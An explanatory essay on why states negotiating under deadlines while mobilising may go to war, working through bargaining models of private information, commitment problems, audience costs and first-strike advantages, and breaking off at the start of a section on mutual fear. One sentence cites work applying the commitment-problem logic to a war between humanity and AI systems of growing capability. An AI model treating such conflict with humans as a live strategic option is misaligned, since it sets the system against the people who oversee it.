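# Negotiating under a deadline while preparing for war, and what it means for AI competition

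## What does it mean to negotiate under a deadline while preparing for war?

On 6 September 1941 Japan's leaders resolved to complete preparations for war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands by late October. Meanwhile, they would use diplomacy to press Japan's demands on the Americans and the British. If by early October they saw no prospect of success, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war", according to the translation in the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*.

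Negotiating under a deadline while preparing for war means holding talks alongside a deadline and a military buildup. The deadline is a date after which a party says, or has privately decided, that it will stop negotiating and act. In a buildup, a state assembles, moves or readies its forces during the crisis. Mobilisation is the form of buildup that calls up and deploys an army. The argument for combining a deadline with a buildup is that the date discourages stalling and the troops make a threat believable. The argument against is that the date can cut off talks that were making progress, while the troops frighten the other side into fighting. It is hard to tell which argument is right, because governments tend to use both deadlines and buildups when a crisis is already going badly.

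### Where deadlines come from

The most visible source of a deadline is a public ultimatum, in which one party makes a demand of another, sets a time limit and threatens a penalty. Because the date is public, the rival can plan around it, and letting it pass is embarrassing for the government that issued the ultimatum.

A government can also set a deadline in private, as the University of Virginia Law Library document shows Japan did. A rival that doesn't know the deadline can't hurry to meet it, but may still miss it.

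Logistics and weather impose limits that nobody chose. Troops cannot stay ready forever, and seasonal weather can make a sea or a road impassable. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives an example from February 1904, when Japan decided to attack Russia. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately, while the navy asked for two more weeks to improve its odds at sea.

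Finally, a state may expect a power shift, meaning a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war. Sometimes it can predict roughly when the shift will happen. The political scientist Jack Levy writes in *Preventive War* that German military leaders in 1914 expected to be able to beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917, when Russia would have finished reforming its army and modernising its railways, they might no longer win a war against Russia and France together.

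These dates differ in who can move them. A government can extend its own ultimatum, though it loses some credibility, and it can change a private date without any public loss of credibility, but it cannot delay the end of summer. It may be able to forestall a power shift without using force. The alternatives Levy lists include building up arms, securing allies and reviving the economy. The date of the shift is also an estimate that may be wrong. One crisis can involve several of these dates at once. A government that fears a power shift in 1917 may privately settle on 1914 as its own deadline and then issue an ultimatum to match, and a military buildup begun to support the talks can create a new logistical limit.

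### Why the two sides should be able to settle

Fearon asks why states go to war even though both sides know beforehand that war is costly and should therefore be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.5, and the war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A, and the same to B. A will accept any share above 0.4. B will accept any division that leaves B more than 0.4, which means any division that gives A less than 0.6. So every share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 beats war for both sides, and these shares make up the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability $p$ and war costs the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$, the range is

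$$(p - c_A,\; p + c_B)$$

The width of the range is the sum of the two sides' costs, 0.2 in the example, however strong either side is. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, so A would get more but the range would be just as wide. An unequal balance of power therefore does not explain a war, and neither does the common claim that both sides expected to gain by fighting. In the example, each side expects to gain 0.4 by fighting, but both would still rather split the prize evenly.

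The result depends on three assumptions, which Fearon considers fairly weak. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side must like gambling everything on a war, and the prize must be divisible.

### Why they may fight anyway

One reason is private information. Suppose A is counting on a weapon that B has never seen and puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while B, for other reasons, also puts its own chance at 0.7. If each values war at 0.6, each will insist on at least that much, and no division of a prize worth 1 can give both sides 0.6.

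Rational leaders could in principle share what they know and find the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Fearon argues that they fail to do so because each side gains by bluffing or hiding information. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how good the Japanese army was. They had no way to convince Russia, and explaining how they planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

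War can also follow when the two sides agree about who would win. Let A make one demand, which B must either accept or fight over. A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that war would do B 0.3 of harm, and a one-in-four chance that it would do only 0.1. B would accept a demand for 0.6 in either case. A demand for 0.8 succeeds three times in four and otherwise brings a war worth 0.4 to A, for an average of 0.7. So A does better on average by demanding 0.8, despite the one-in-four risk of war. B could announce that war would do it little harm, but it would say this whether or not it was true, so A learns nothing from the announcement. A can learn only from actions that a less determined B would avoid, and Fearon lists mobilising troops as one of them.

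Commitment problems can cause war even when neither side has any secrets. Both sides prefer some settlement to fighting, but one would later gain by breaking it and cannot make a binding promise not to. Suppose state A's chance of beating state B is 0.5 this year and 0.8 next year. Today, both prefer an even split to war. Next year A could demand up to 0.9, and B would do no better by fighting. A can promise now not to demand more than 0.5, but no higher authority can enforce a promise between states. If B cares enough about the years to come, it may fight while its chances are still even. In Fearon's argument, the declining state does not have to expect an attack; it fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same reasoning to a conflict between humanity and AI systems whose capabilities keep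 growing. A first-strike advantage, where attacking first raises the chance of winning, creates a related problem, since neither side can credibly promise not to attack.

Scholars dispute whether indivisible stakes are a separate reason for war. If only one prince can sit on a throne, one side gets 1 and the other gets 0, and neither share falls in the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that both sides would prefer to war. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much, because states can add side payments, link the issue to others, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) goes further and argues, it seems rightly, that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. A coin toss for the throne would be worth 0.5 to each side, which is better than a war worth 0.4. But the loser of the toss would hold nothing and could still start a war worth 0.4, so the difficulty is getting the loser to respect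 the result.

### Preemptive and preventive war

A state fights a preemptive war when it attacks because it believes the enemy is about to attack. It fights a preventive war when it attacks because it expects the enemy to be stronger later. Levy adds that the preemptor does not want a war but feels it has no choice, whereas the preventer wants one now to avoid the risk of a worse one later. Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in practice.

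Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive or strategy. He is wary of treating preventive war as a type of war, because most wars have several causes and he can think of no case in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a paper in a US defence department reading room, makes the more basic objection that much of the distinction between preemption and prevention expresses a moral preference for peace and adds little to analysis. That objection has some force when historians label whole wars, in which the two motives often mix. The distinction is still useful for studying deadlines and buildups, because a rival's troop movements increase the fear of imminent attack, while its growth increases the fear of decline. Pulling back the troops may ease the fear of attack, but it doesn't slow the growth that causes the fear of decline.

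### When preparation fulfils its own prophecy

The suspicion that preparing for war brings war on is much older than these models. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) gave it its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. A self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false belief and leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In Merton's parable, depositors hear in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent, and the bank fails because they rush to withdraw their money. Merton also described two nations that come to think war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to produce the war.

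Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets a stricter test, under which a belief is self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If the enemy would have attacked anyway, the belief that it was aggressive was correct but not self-fulfilling. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening and think their belief merely reflects the facts.

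The strict test rules out many cases, including most of the bank failures in Merton's own setting. Biggs reviews studies of American banks in the 1930s, including work on the Chicago panic of 1932, and reports that the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. There is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. An onlooker would have seen a panic followed by a collapse whether or not the bank had been solvent.

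A war counts as self-fulfilling escalation only if each side's preparations against it gave the other a reason to fight that it would otherwise have lacked. In the example, the preparations must have narrowed the range between 0.4 and 0.6, or made it harder for the two sides to agree on something inside it. Biggs's requirement of a misunderstanding seems too strict here, since leaders can know that their mobilisation alarms the enemy and still judge it too dangerous to stop. But his account of why people act on doubtful beliefs still applies. They do so when waiting is harmful and when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A state may lose much more by wrongly staying passive than by wrongly attacking, and a deadline makes waiting for better evidence more harmful.

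### Three readings of the same war

Suppose a government sets a date, gathers its forces, goes on talking, and then fights. There are three rival explanations:

- The deadline and the buildup caused the war. Without them the two sides would probably have settled, or at least gone on quarrelling without fighting.
- They revealed an existing resolve to fight. One side had already decided to go to war unless it got a certain minimum, and the date and the troops were how its rival could find this out. Dropping them would have left the resolve in place and the rival worse informed.
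- The government chose them because war was already likely. This would be a selection effect: deadlines and buildups keep company with war because governments mainly use them in disputes that are already close to it.

Whether a government should avoid deadlines depends on which explanation is right. If deadlines cause wars, it should avoid them. If deadlines reveal resolve, avoiding them could make a miscalculation more likely. If they are only a symptom, avoiding them hardly matters. More than one explanation can also hold for a single war. A government can show a rival its resolve by mobilising because mobilisation carries a real risk of war, which an irresolute government would not run. Fearon concludes that such signals may even increase the danger, so the same order to mobilise could both reveal resolve and help to cause the war.

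In a single case, private records from before the deadline are the best evidence of what caused the war. If they show that a cabinet had already decided to fight for terms its rival would never grant, the war probably came from that existing resolve. Records showing that leaders were still interested in an offer, but dropped it because the date had arrived or the troops could not wait, suggest that the deadline or the military preparations caused the war. Public statements are much weaker evidence because everyone has an incentive to bluff.

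The order in which the two sides moved does not reliably show which one caused a war. Levy, following the historian Fritz Fischer, argues that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first to shift the blame. Historians contest that view, but if it is right, a simple chronology would make the Russian mobilisation look like the cause of a war that German leaders already wanted.

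To detect a selection effect, researchers have to compare many crises. They could adapt a method Biggs describes for schools, which measures pupils' performance at the start, then the teacher's expectations, then performance at the end, and tests whether the expectations help predict the final performance beyond what the initial performance predicts. For crises, researchers would grade the danger before anyone sets a deadline, then check whether crises with a deadline and a buildup ended in war more often than equally dangerous ones without. If the difference disappears when they compare equally dangerous crises, selection explains it. The grading is the weak point, because governments act on signs of danger that no dataset records. Simulated crises avoid this problem because an experimenter can assign the deadline at random, but the players do not face a real war.

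*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Good archives may still establish that leaders in one crisis gave an order because a date had come, but not how much such dates raise the odds of war in general.

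## Do deadlines make agreement more likely?

People who bargain against a fixed time limit tend to agree only in the last moments, which economists call the deadline effect. In the standard demonstration, by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), players bargained anonymously through computers over how to divide lottery tickets for a prize, and got nothing if time ran out. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. When the experimenters changed other features of the game, the terms of the agreements shifted much more than their timing did. *Optimism, deadline effect, and stochastic deadlines* points out that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory, as when unions and employers settle at the last minute.

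People who agree just before a deadline might have agreed anyway with more time, so the deadline effect doesn't show that deadlines make agreement more likely. To test that, researchers have to compare negotiators under more and less time pressure. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled the results of many such comparisons. Under high time pressure, negotiators conceded more, cooperated more and were more likely to reach agreement. Time pressure affected their strategy more when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple, and its effects were weaker when the opponent was inflexible.

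In a laboratory experiment in *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations* (Carnevale and Lawler, 1986), a short time limit led to failed talks and poor deals only when the negotiators were both self-interested. An international crisis usually involves several issues, an inflexible opponent and two governments that care mostly about their own interests. The average laboratory result is therefore a weak guide to how a deadline would affect crisis negotiations.

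### Should a negotiator reveal the date?

Most negotiators who face a private deadline think they should hide it, especially if they are in a weak position. *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (Moore, 2004) calls this secrecy self-destructive. A related experiment, *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, varied whether the negotiators were short of time, whether the other side knew it, and how good each side's alternative to an agreement was. Negotiators did better when they revealed their deadlines, even if their alternatives were poor.

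This is probably because one party's final deadline is also the other's. *Tik tok tactics*, an article from the business school Esade, gives the example of a house sale in which the buyer's good mortgage terms were about to expire. If they did, the buyer could lose the house and the sellers could lose a keen buyer. A seller who doesn't know about the deadline may hold out for a better price until the buyer has gone.

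A government that hides its deadline runs the same risk, but the experiments leave out the main reason it might want secrecy, which is that a rival who learns when it will attack can prepare defences or attack first. A house seller who learns of the buyer's deadline can only concede faster or slower.

### Why bargainers wait

The deadline effect is hard to explain with simple bargaining theory. Suppose two players take turns proposing how to divide a prize, and the prize disappears after the tenth proposal. Whoever makes the tenth can demand almost all of it, because the other player would get nothing by refusing. Both can work this out at the start. If waiting leaves them any worse off, they should agree on that division straight away, because they "know how the game will end, and prefer to hasten the inevitable" (*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, 2025).

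Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, explain the waiting by changing two features of this game. Their players can choose when to make an offer, and each offer takes a random amount of time to arrive. Suppose an offer is equally likely to take any time from zero to sixty minutes. If a player sends one with fifteen minutes left, the rival will have almost no chance to make a counter-offer, and so must accept or most likely get nothing. But the offer has only a one-in-four chance of arriving in time. An offer sent with forty-five minutes left has a three-in-four chance, though the rival may be able to answer it.

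Each player is therefore tempted to wait until the rival can no longer reply, but risks waiting too long. In Ma and Manove's equilibrium, the players wait early in the game, make and reject offers later, and either agree late or sometimes miss the deadline. On average they split the prize almost evenly, presumably because neither can be sure of making the last offer. The model fits diplomacy quite well, since an offer between governments has to pass through ambassadors, translators and cabinets before anyone can accept it.

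Other models produce the same delay from different assumptions. In *Optimism, deadline effect, and stochastic deadlines*, both sides are too optimistic about their own bargaining power, so each expects to do well by waiting until the deadline. The delay disappears if the deadline is random and the players can make offers very frequently, because there is then no known last moment to wait for. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* instead assumes that players forget what they have already done and lose track of the date. The paper presents this as a realistic description of organisations whose members communicate badly.

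*Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (Fuchs and Skrzypacz, 2013) comes closest to the problem states face. A seller makes a series of offers to a buyer, and only the buyer knows how much the good is worth to them. The seller would like to charge more to buyers who value the good more, but cannot promise to keep the price high after a refusal. When the seller can revise the price very often, some buyers accept during the talks, a large group accepts at the deadline, and others never accept. The worse off the two sides would be without a deal, the more often they reach one, and the larger the share of deals made at the deadline.

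### A final demand to an opponent of unknown toughness

At the end of a negotiation there is time for only one more demand, and the side making it may not know how much the other would give up to avoid a war. State A faced this problem in the earlier single-demand example. It could expect to get 0.4 of a prize by fighting, while a tough opponent would concede up to 0.6 to avoid a fight and a weak one up to 0.8. Suppose A now thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its opponent is tough.

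A can have 0.6 safely. A demand for 0.8, which a tough opponent would fight over, gives it on average

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.68$$

A therefore demands 0.8, which leads to war 30% of the time. A bargaining range always exists, but A's demand falls outside it when the opponent is tough. Compared with the safe demand, A gains 0.08 on average and the opponent loses 0.14. The difference of 0.06 is the average loss from war.

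Now let $q$ be the chance that the opponent is tough. The risky demand is worth

$$0.8(1-q) + 0.4q = 0.8 - 0.4q$$

to A, which is more than 0.6 only if $q$ is below 0.5. Once A thinks its opponent is more likely to be tough than weak, it makes the safe demand and there is no war. The danger is therefore greatest just below that point. An opponent with a 0.1 chance of being tough faces the risky demand but usually gives in, while one with a 0.49 chance faces the same demand and fights almost half the time.

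The result also depends on how bad war would be for A. If A expected only 0.1 from fighting, the risky demand would be worth 0.59 on average, so A would choose the safe demand, worth 0.6. This is a simple version of the pattern in Fuchs and Skrzypacz, where a worse outcome from failing to agree leads to more deals.

### What a second offer would change

If A left time for two demands, it could ask for 0.8 first and, if the opponent refused, come down to 0.6. If every weak opponent accepted the first demand, A would get 0.8 from the weak ones and 0.6 from the tough ones, an average of 0.74, and nobody would fight.

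But a weak opponent now has a reason to hold out. If it accepts A's demand for 0.8 of the prize, it keeps 0.2. If it refuses and A lowers the demand to 0.6, it keeps 0.4. So weak opponents will refuse too, and a refusal no longer proves that the opponent is tough.

Suppose neither side loses anything by waiting and there are 100 such crises, with 30 tough opponents and 70 weak ones. If they all refuse the first demand, A learns nothing, still puts the chance of toughness at 0.3, and demands 0.8 again. If some weak opponents accept early, those who remain are more likely to be tough. A will stick to 0.8 only if at least half of the remaining opponents are weak, so at most 40 weak opponents can accept early. If more did, A would lower its final demand to 0.6, and those who had accepted 0.8 would have done better to wait. So up to 40 crises end early, the other weak opponents give in at the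 deadline, and 30 crises still end in war. The second offer affects when the two sides settle but not how many wars there are.

In this example, the chance to make another offer after the last one would prevent the war. Only a tough opponent refuses the final demand for 0.8, so after a refusal A knows whom it is facing and would rather take 0.6 than fight for 0.4. If A can extend the talks, it will. Weak opponents can foresee this, so they have no reason to accept the demand for 0.8 either. A ends up with 0.6 from every opponent, and there is no war. A deadline that A cannot go back on raises its expected share from 0.6 to 0.68, but creates a 30% chance of war.

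This changes if bargainers lose something by waiting, because an opponent can then wait to prove that it is tough. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models buyers and sellers with private information. In the model, the two sides always trade when both could gain, but only after a delay that reduces their gains. The paper opens with a newspaper report from Panmunjom in 1969, where an American general and a North Korean general sat in silence with folded arms for four and a half hours. The American was waiting for the North Korean to propose a recess.

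In the example, a weak opponent gains 0.2 by passing for a tough one. If it lost 0.05 for each month of waiting, it would lose more than it gained by holding out for five months, so A could treat a five-month refusal as good evidence of toughness. A tough opponent would also have to lose less by waiting, and A would have to concede a little more than before to make the wait worthwhile. A deadline after two months would end this process before A had learned anything.

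More time does not always help, though. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) studies two parties who have to make a joint decision and can learn from each other's willingness to bear delay. A deadline can lead them to stall, where they stop making concessions for a while and start again at the end, or to deadlock, where they stop for good. Extending the deadline hurts them if they are stalling, because they only wait longer, but helps them if they are deadlocked. When their initial conflict is moderate, the best deadline is neither immediate nor infinitely far away. This is hard to apply in practice because someone watching the talks sees nobody conceding in either case.

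### Deadlines in peace negotiations

The best evidence on real conflicts comes from *Time to Agree* (Pinfari 2010), which compares 68 rounds of negotiation in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. Pinfari counted two kinds of time pressure. Practical deadlines came from events such as an election or the end of a ceasefire. Artificial deadlines came from the negotiators or mediators, for example when a third country hosted a summit or a mediator set a date. Most of the talks had no practical deadline, but 62% took place under fairly strong artificial pressure. In 15 of them, someone openly used a deadline to push the parties towards a deal.

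Forty of the talks produced broad agreements, 19 produced more limited ones such as truces, and nine failed. Pinfari scored each case from 0 to 1 on conditions such as time pressure and the intensity of the fighting, then looked for combinations of conditions that regularly occurred with a given result. A consistency score near 1 means nearly all cases with the combination had the result.

Broad agreements were associated with time pressure when the war had reached a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither side can win and both are suffering (consistency 0.79). But they were also associated with low time pressure and strong outside intervention (0.77). Among the combinations that included time pressure as a factor, only low pressure with less intense fighting was associated with lasting agreements (0.80). These scores are close to the minimum that Pinfari considers acceptable, so they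 are only limited evidence of a pattern.

The argument for going slowly was strongest when the talks covered many issues, or when each side had trouble making decisions internally. Pinfari's case studies include the war on Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea. New Zealand, which helped start the peace process there, rejected deadlines, and the rebel groups had time to reach agreements among themselves before the official talks. Under a deadline, a leader may sign before their own side has agreed to the terms, and such an agreement may soon collapse.

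Deadlines did help in some places. Pinfari also compares the talks that ended the Bosnian war at Dayton in 1995 with the failed Israeli-Palestinian summit at Camp David in 2000, and concludes that time pressure worked in such talks only when mediators used it to break a deadlock over a specific, limited point. Deadlines may also go with lasting agreements in the most violent wars. Among 20 rounds of talks in intense conflicts with a painful stalemate and strong outside involvement, high artificial pressure was part of some combinations of conditions that led to durable settlements. Pinfari warns against making much of this because the group is so small.

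Time pressure also mattered less than how complicated the dispute was. When Pinfari reduced the main model to its strongest conditions, time pressure dropped out. Mediators often set deadlines because talks are already stuck, so an agreement signed under a deadline may fail because the conflict was already harder to settle. The same selection effect makes it difficult to judge whether deadlines cause wars.

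### Ending an offer and starting a war

Neither Pinfari's cases nor the laboratory experiments are much like negotiating before a date on which one side will attack. In most of Pinfari's cases, the war had already begun and continued if the two sides missed the deadline. In the experiments, participants who miss the deadline go home without the money.

Many deadlines merely end an offer. *Ultimatum Deadlines* examines how long a proposer should leave an offer open. A proposer who knows the other party's situation should choose the shortest time that the other party would accept, while one who is unsure should usually allow longer. In the experiment, the proposers chose deadlines that were too short. Proposers who make this mistake lose the deal, but they can often come back later with a better offer. If A's demand for 0.8 simply lapsed, A could return next month and ask for 0.6.

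If the deadline starts a war, the same mistake leads to fighting an opponent that might have agreed a little later. The threat of war may well make agreement more likely, since both sides have more to lose. But a failure rate that would be tolerable in wage talks can be disastrous between states, and a later offer cannot undo the war.

The two kinds of deadline also differ in what it takes to enforce them. A mortgage offer expires unless the bank renews it, and an experimenter stops the clock whatever the players want. A government that has threatened war must order the attack, just when its opponent's refusal has shown that the government would do better to demand less. The opponent can foresee this and may doubt the threat. To make its deadline credible, the government therefore needs to make backing down harder or fighting more attractive, and it can try to do both by assembling an army.

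## How can a military buildup bring on the war it prepares for?

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares two ways a government can make a threat believable, tying its hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they take a public position that people at home will punish them for abandoning. They sink costs when they spend money they cannot get back, as in Fearon's example of mobilising troops.

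Suppose state A would get 0.45 of a prize by backing down and 0.4 by fighting. If it has already spent 0.03 on troops who make no difference to the war, both figures fall by 0.03 and A still prefers to back down. The spending shows that A cares about the prize but doesn't commit A to fighting. If A has instead publicly promised not to back down, and would lose 0.1 by breaking that promise, backing down is worth only 0.35 and A will fight.

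Slantchev (2005) objects in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation is rarely a pure sunk cost, because sending troops towards a likely war zone also improves the odds of winning. If spending the 0.03 on mobilisation raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, then after that expense fighting is worth 0.47 to A and backing down is worth 0.42. A now prefers fighting to backing down, although it raised the army to support a threat.

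### Mobilising against an opponent of unknown resolve

In Slantchev's model, one state holds a territory that a challenger may want. The holder raises a force first, without knowing how much the challenger values the territory. The challenger can respond by raising its own. The holder then gives up, attacks or stands firm. If it stands firm, the challenger must attack or give up.

In one worked example, the holder values the territory at 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the most the challenger could value it, and the challenger would lose very little by fighting. The holder does best by spending 0.25 on its force. A challenger who values the territory at less than 0.36 stays out. One who values it at 0.55 or more spends 0.50, which is enough to make the holder give up. A challenger in between won't spend that much, so it raises a smaller force and attacks. War follows in 19% of all crises, and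 in 30% of those in which the challenger mobilises.

The largest forces all led to peace, with the holder giving up the territory. But someone who studied a hundred of these crises would find war only where the challenger had mobilised, and so might blame the mobilisation.

War breaks out partly because the holder doesn't know how much the challenger values the territory. If it knew that the challenger valued it at 0.5, the holder would spend 0.37 and the challenger would stay out. Before spending anything, the holder would rather give up than fight. Once it has spent 0.37, giving up would leave it with −0.37 and fighting with no worse than −0.05, so its threat to fight is credible. Not knowing the challenger's valuation, it spends 0.25, which is too little to keep such a challenger out but enough that the challenger would rather fight than pay for a force that would make the holder give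 up. When the war starts, both sides' threats are credible and both sides know it. They fight because neither has made war bad enough for the other to prefer giving up.

If fighting would cost the challenger much more, the holder spends only 0.07 and gives way whenever the challenger mobilises. About 13% of challengers who mobilise are bluffing. The holder still gives way because the rest would fight, and the challenger's army has already reduced the holder's chance of winning. In Fearon's models, where a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands, nobody bluffs. If Slantchev is right, a mobilisation is weaker evidence of resolve than those models imply, and also harder to distinguish from preparation for an attack.

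### When neither side will back down

A crisis can also become harder to leave the longer it lasts. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis in which two leaders decide at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The public at home penalizes a leader who backs down, and this penalty, called an audience cost, grows as the confrontation goes on.

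Suppose a government that backs down keeps 0.42 of the prize, while war is worth 0.40. If the audience cost grows by 0.005 a day, backing down is worth 0.40 after four days, the same as war, and less after that. If the same is true of the rival, neither will back down after the fourth day and war is certain. The days before that are still useful, because governments reluctant to go to war back down, and each side learns something from the other's decision to stay in.

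A public deadline can impose most of this loss at once. If letting the date pass without acting lowers the government's payoff by 0.03, backing down is worth 0.42 the day before and 0.39 the day after. As the government intended, the rival then has a good reason to concede before the date, and the government has a good reason not to let it pass without acting. But if the rival has also issued an ultimatum, both may be unable to back down by the following morning.

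The model allows a leader to attack, back down or carry on, but not to compromise. In the example, an even split would give each side 0.5. Until the twentieth day, a leader would do better to accept that split than to go to war, even if the public punished accepting it as harshly as backing down. Lock-in is therefore most plausible where leaders cannot present a compromise as anything but defeat.

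It is also uncertain whether audience costs are large enough to lock leaders into war. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager 2011) estimates how much approval American presidents lose by backing down compared with their other options, including war. In some circumstances the loss is so large that a president would certainly prefer fighting a war without winning it to backing down. Slantchev thinks it "heroic" to assume that damage to something as vague as national honour outweighs the destruction of a war. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes continuing disputes over whether audience costs exist and how to measure them. Slantchev's objection isn't decisive, because a leader who fears for their job may not weigh the public's losses against their own as he does. But it is harder to establish that public opinion locks leaders in than that an army physically changes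 the odds of winning.

### An advantage that runs out

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 in normal times and 0.65 while its army is mobilised, so that war is worth 0.55 to A during mobilisation. The army has to go home at the end of October, after which A expects an even split, worth 0.5. If B offers nothing before then, A does better by fighting.

B would much rather make an offer, because war against the mobilised army is worth only 0.25 to it. Suppose B promises that in December it will give A 0.58 of the prize. By then the army has gone and war is again worth 0.4 to each side, so B can refuse to hand over more than half. A can foresee this in October, so it has no reason to accept the promise. This is a commitment problem, and its deadline is the end of October, even if nobody has announced one.

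B can solve the problem by handing over the 0.58 in October. It then keeps 0.42, which is more than the 0.4 it would get by fighting in December, so it has no reason to try to take the 0.58 back. Any transfer between 0.55 and 0.6 works, because A attacks in October if it gets less than 0.55 and B attacks in December if A gets more than 0.6. The transfer can be territory, money already paid or weapons already scrapped, but usually not a promise about future conduct, because B can break it once the troops have left.

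The solution fails if mobilising the army shifts power too much. If it raised A's chance of winning to 0.75, A would insist on at least 0.65 while mobilised, but B would later fight to recover anything above 0.6. Tarar (2013), in *Military Mobilization and Commitment Problems*, shows that in a model with one take-it-or-leave-it offer and no secrets, war occurs if and only if the power shift caused by mobilisation is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total cost of war that a settlement would save. The surplus in the example is 0.2, so a settlement is possible with a shift of 0.15 but not with one of 0.25.

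The same shift can make B attack before A's army is ready. While A's troops are assembling, B still has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.4 to it. Once A's chance of winning reaches 0.75, A will accept no less than 0.65, which leaves B with at most 0.35. B would therefore rather fight early. A large buildup can create two dangerous periods, one before the army is ready and one before it has to go home. In a further version of Tarar's model where mobilising takes time, wars occur under broader conditions than the simple rule implies.

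Tarar also adds private information to the model, so mobilising can show resolve as well as shift power. Under some conditions, the commitment problem outweighs the signal and mobilisation makes war certain. A government that thinks only about how convincing its buildup looks may therefore overlook the greater danger that the shift in power will lead to war.

*The Effects of Different Types of Military Mobilization* (2004) distinguishes private mobilisation, which seeks the advantage of a surprise attack, from public mobilisation, which seeks a diplomatic advantage. *Mobilization Follies in International Relations* (2019) argues that public mobilisation can also end in war, even when a government raises an army only for bargaining. The government has already paid for the army, the army gives it a temporary military advantage, and fighting is a way to get something for the money.

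If A can easily bring the army back, the problem is smaller. Suppose remobilising would reduce A's payoff by 0.03. B then knows that A will return and fight if left with less than 0.52 in December. A still gains 0.03 by fighting in October instead of accepting 0.52 later, but that is less than the 0.05 it gained when it could not return. A buildup is therefore most dangerous when it is hardest to repeat, which is also when it is the strongest signal.

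Some laboratory evidence supports the general logic. In Abbink, Dong and Huang's *Preventive Wars* (2022), one player made an offer in each of two stages, and the other accepted it or fought. The proposer's chance of winning a fight rose between the stages. Players fought less often when the rise was smaller and when the proposer could commit to a future offer. Communication and repeated play also reduced fighting. The responding player's chances would worsen after a fixed moment, as A's would after the end of October.

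### When striking first decides the war

So far it hasn't mattered who attacks first. Suppose now that whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. A and B can each expect to get 0.55 by attacking first, so each will demand at least that much to stay at peace. These demands add up to 1.1, but the prize is worth only 1, so any division leaves at least one side with a reason to attack.

Fearon gives the general condition. Let $p_f$ be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and $p_s$ its chance if B does. The settlements that neither side would attack to overturn give A a share in the range

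$$(p_f - c_A,\; p_s + c_B)$$

The range disappears when

$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B$$

that is, when the gap between striking first and being struck exceeds the total cost of war. In the example the gap is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 and the total cost is 0.2.

Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. Many agreements survive because anyone who breaks them can expect retaliation later, but that threat doesn't deter a gunslinger who can kill the other with the first shot.

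Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another large and rapid power shift, because a state that doesn't strike lets the advantage pass to its opponent. In the October example, A's advantage ran out on a set date whatever B did, while a first-strike advantage can pass to the enemy at any moment. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that such explanations account for how a war begins but not for how fighting removes the commitment problem, so it isn't clear why the two sides can make peace later.

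A buildup can create a first-strike advantage where there was none. Aircraft moved to forward bases can reach the enemy sooner, but the enemy can also reach them sooner and destroy them on the ground. According to Fearon's (1997) summary in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued more broadly in 1978 that wars become more likely when technology, geography and politics make attacking cheaper and more effective.

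A buildup of offensive weapons doesn't always bring war closer. The effect depends on what "offensive advantage" means, and the most dangerous weapons are those that are deadly if used first but vulnerable otherwise. In Fearon's 1995 analysis, the commitment problem arises only if attacking first improves the odds of winning. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending but doesn't improve the odds of winning, the bargaining range narrows without creating a commitment problem. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, states that care most about survival may find war less attractive, and the bargaining range may widen.

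### Afraid of the other side's fear

Two states may attack each other even when a peaceful settlement would satisfy both. Suppose states A and B each hold half of a prize and choose at the same moment whether to wait or attack. If both wait, each keeps 0.5. If both attack, each gets 0.4. If only one attacks, it wins with probability 0.55, and the expected payoffs are 0.45 for the attacker and 0.35 for the victim.

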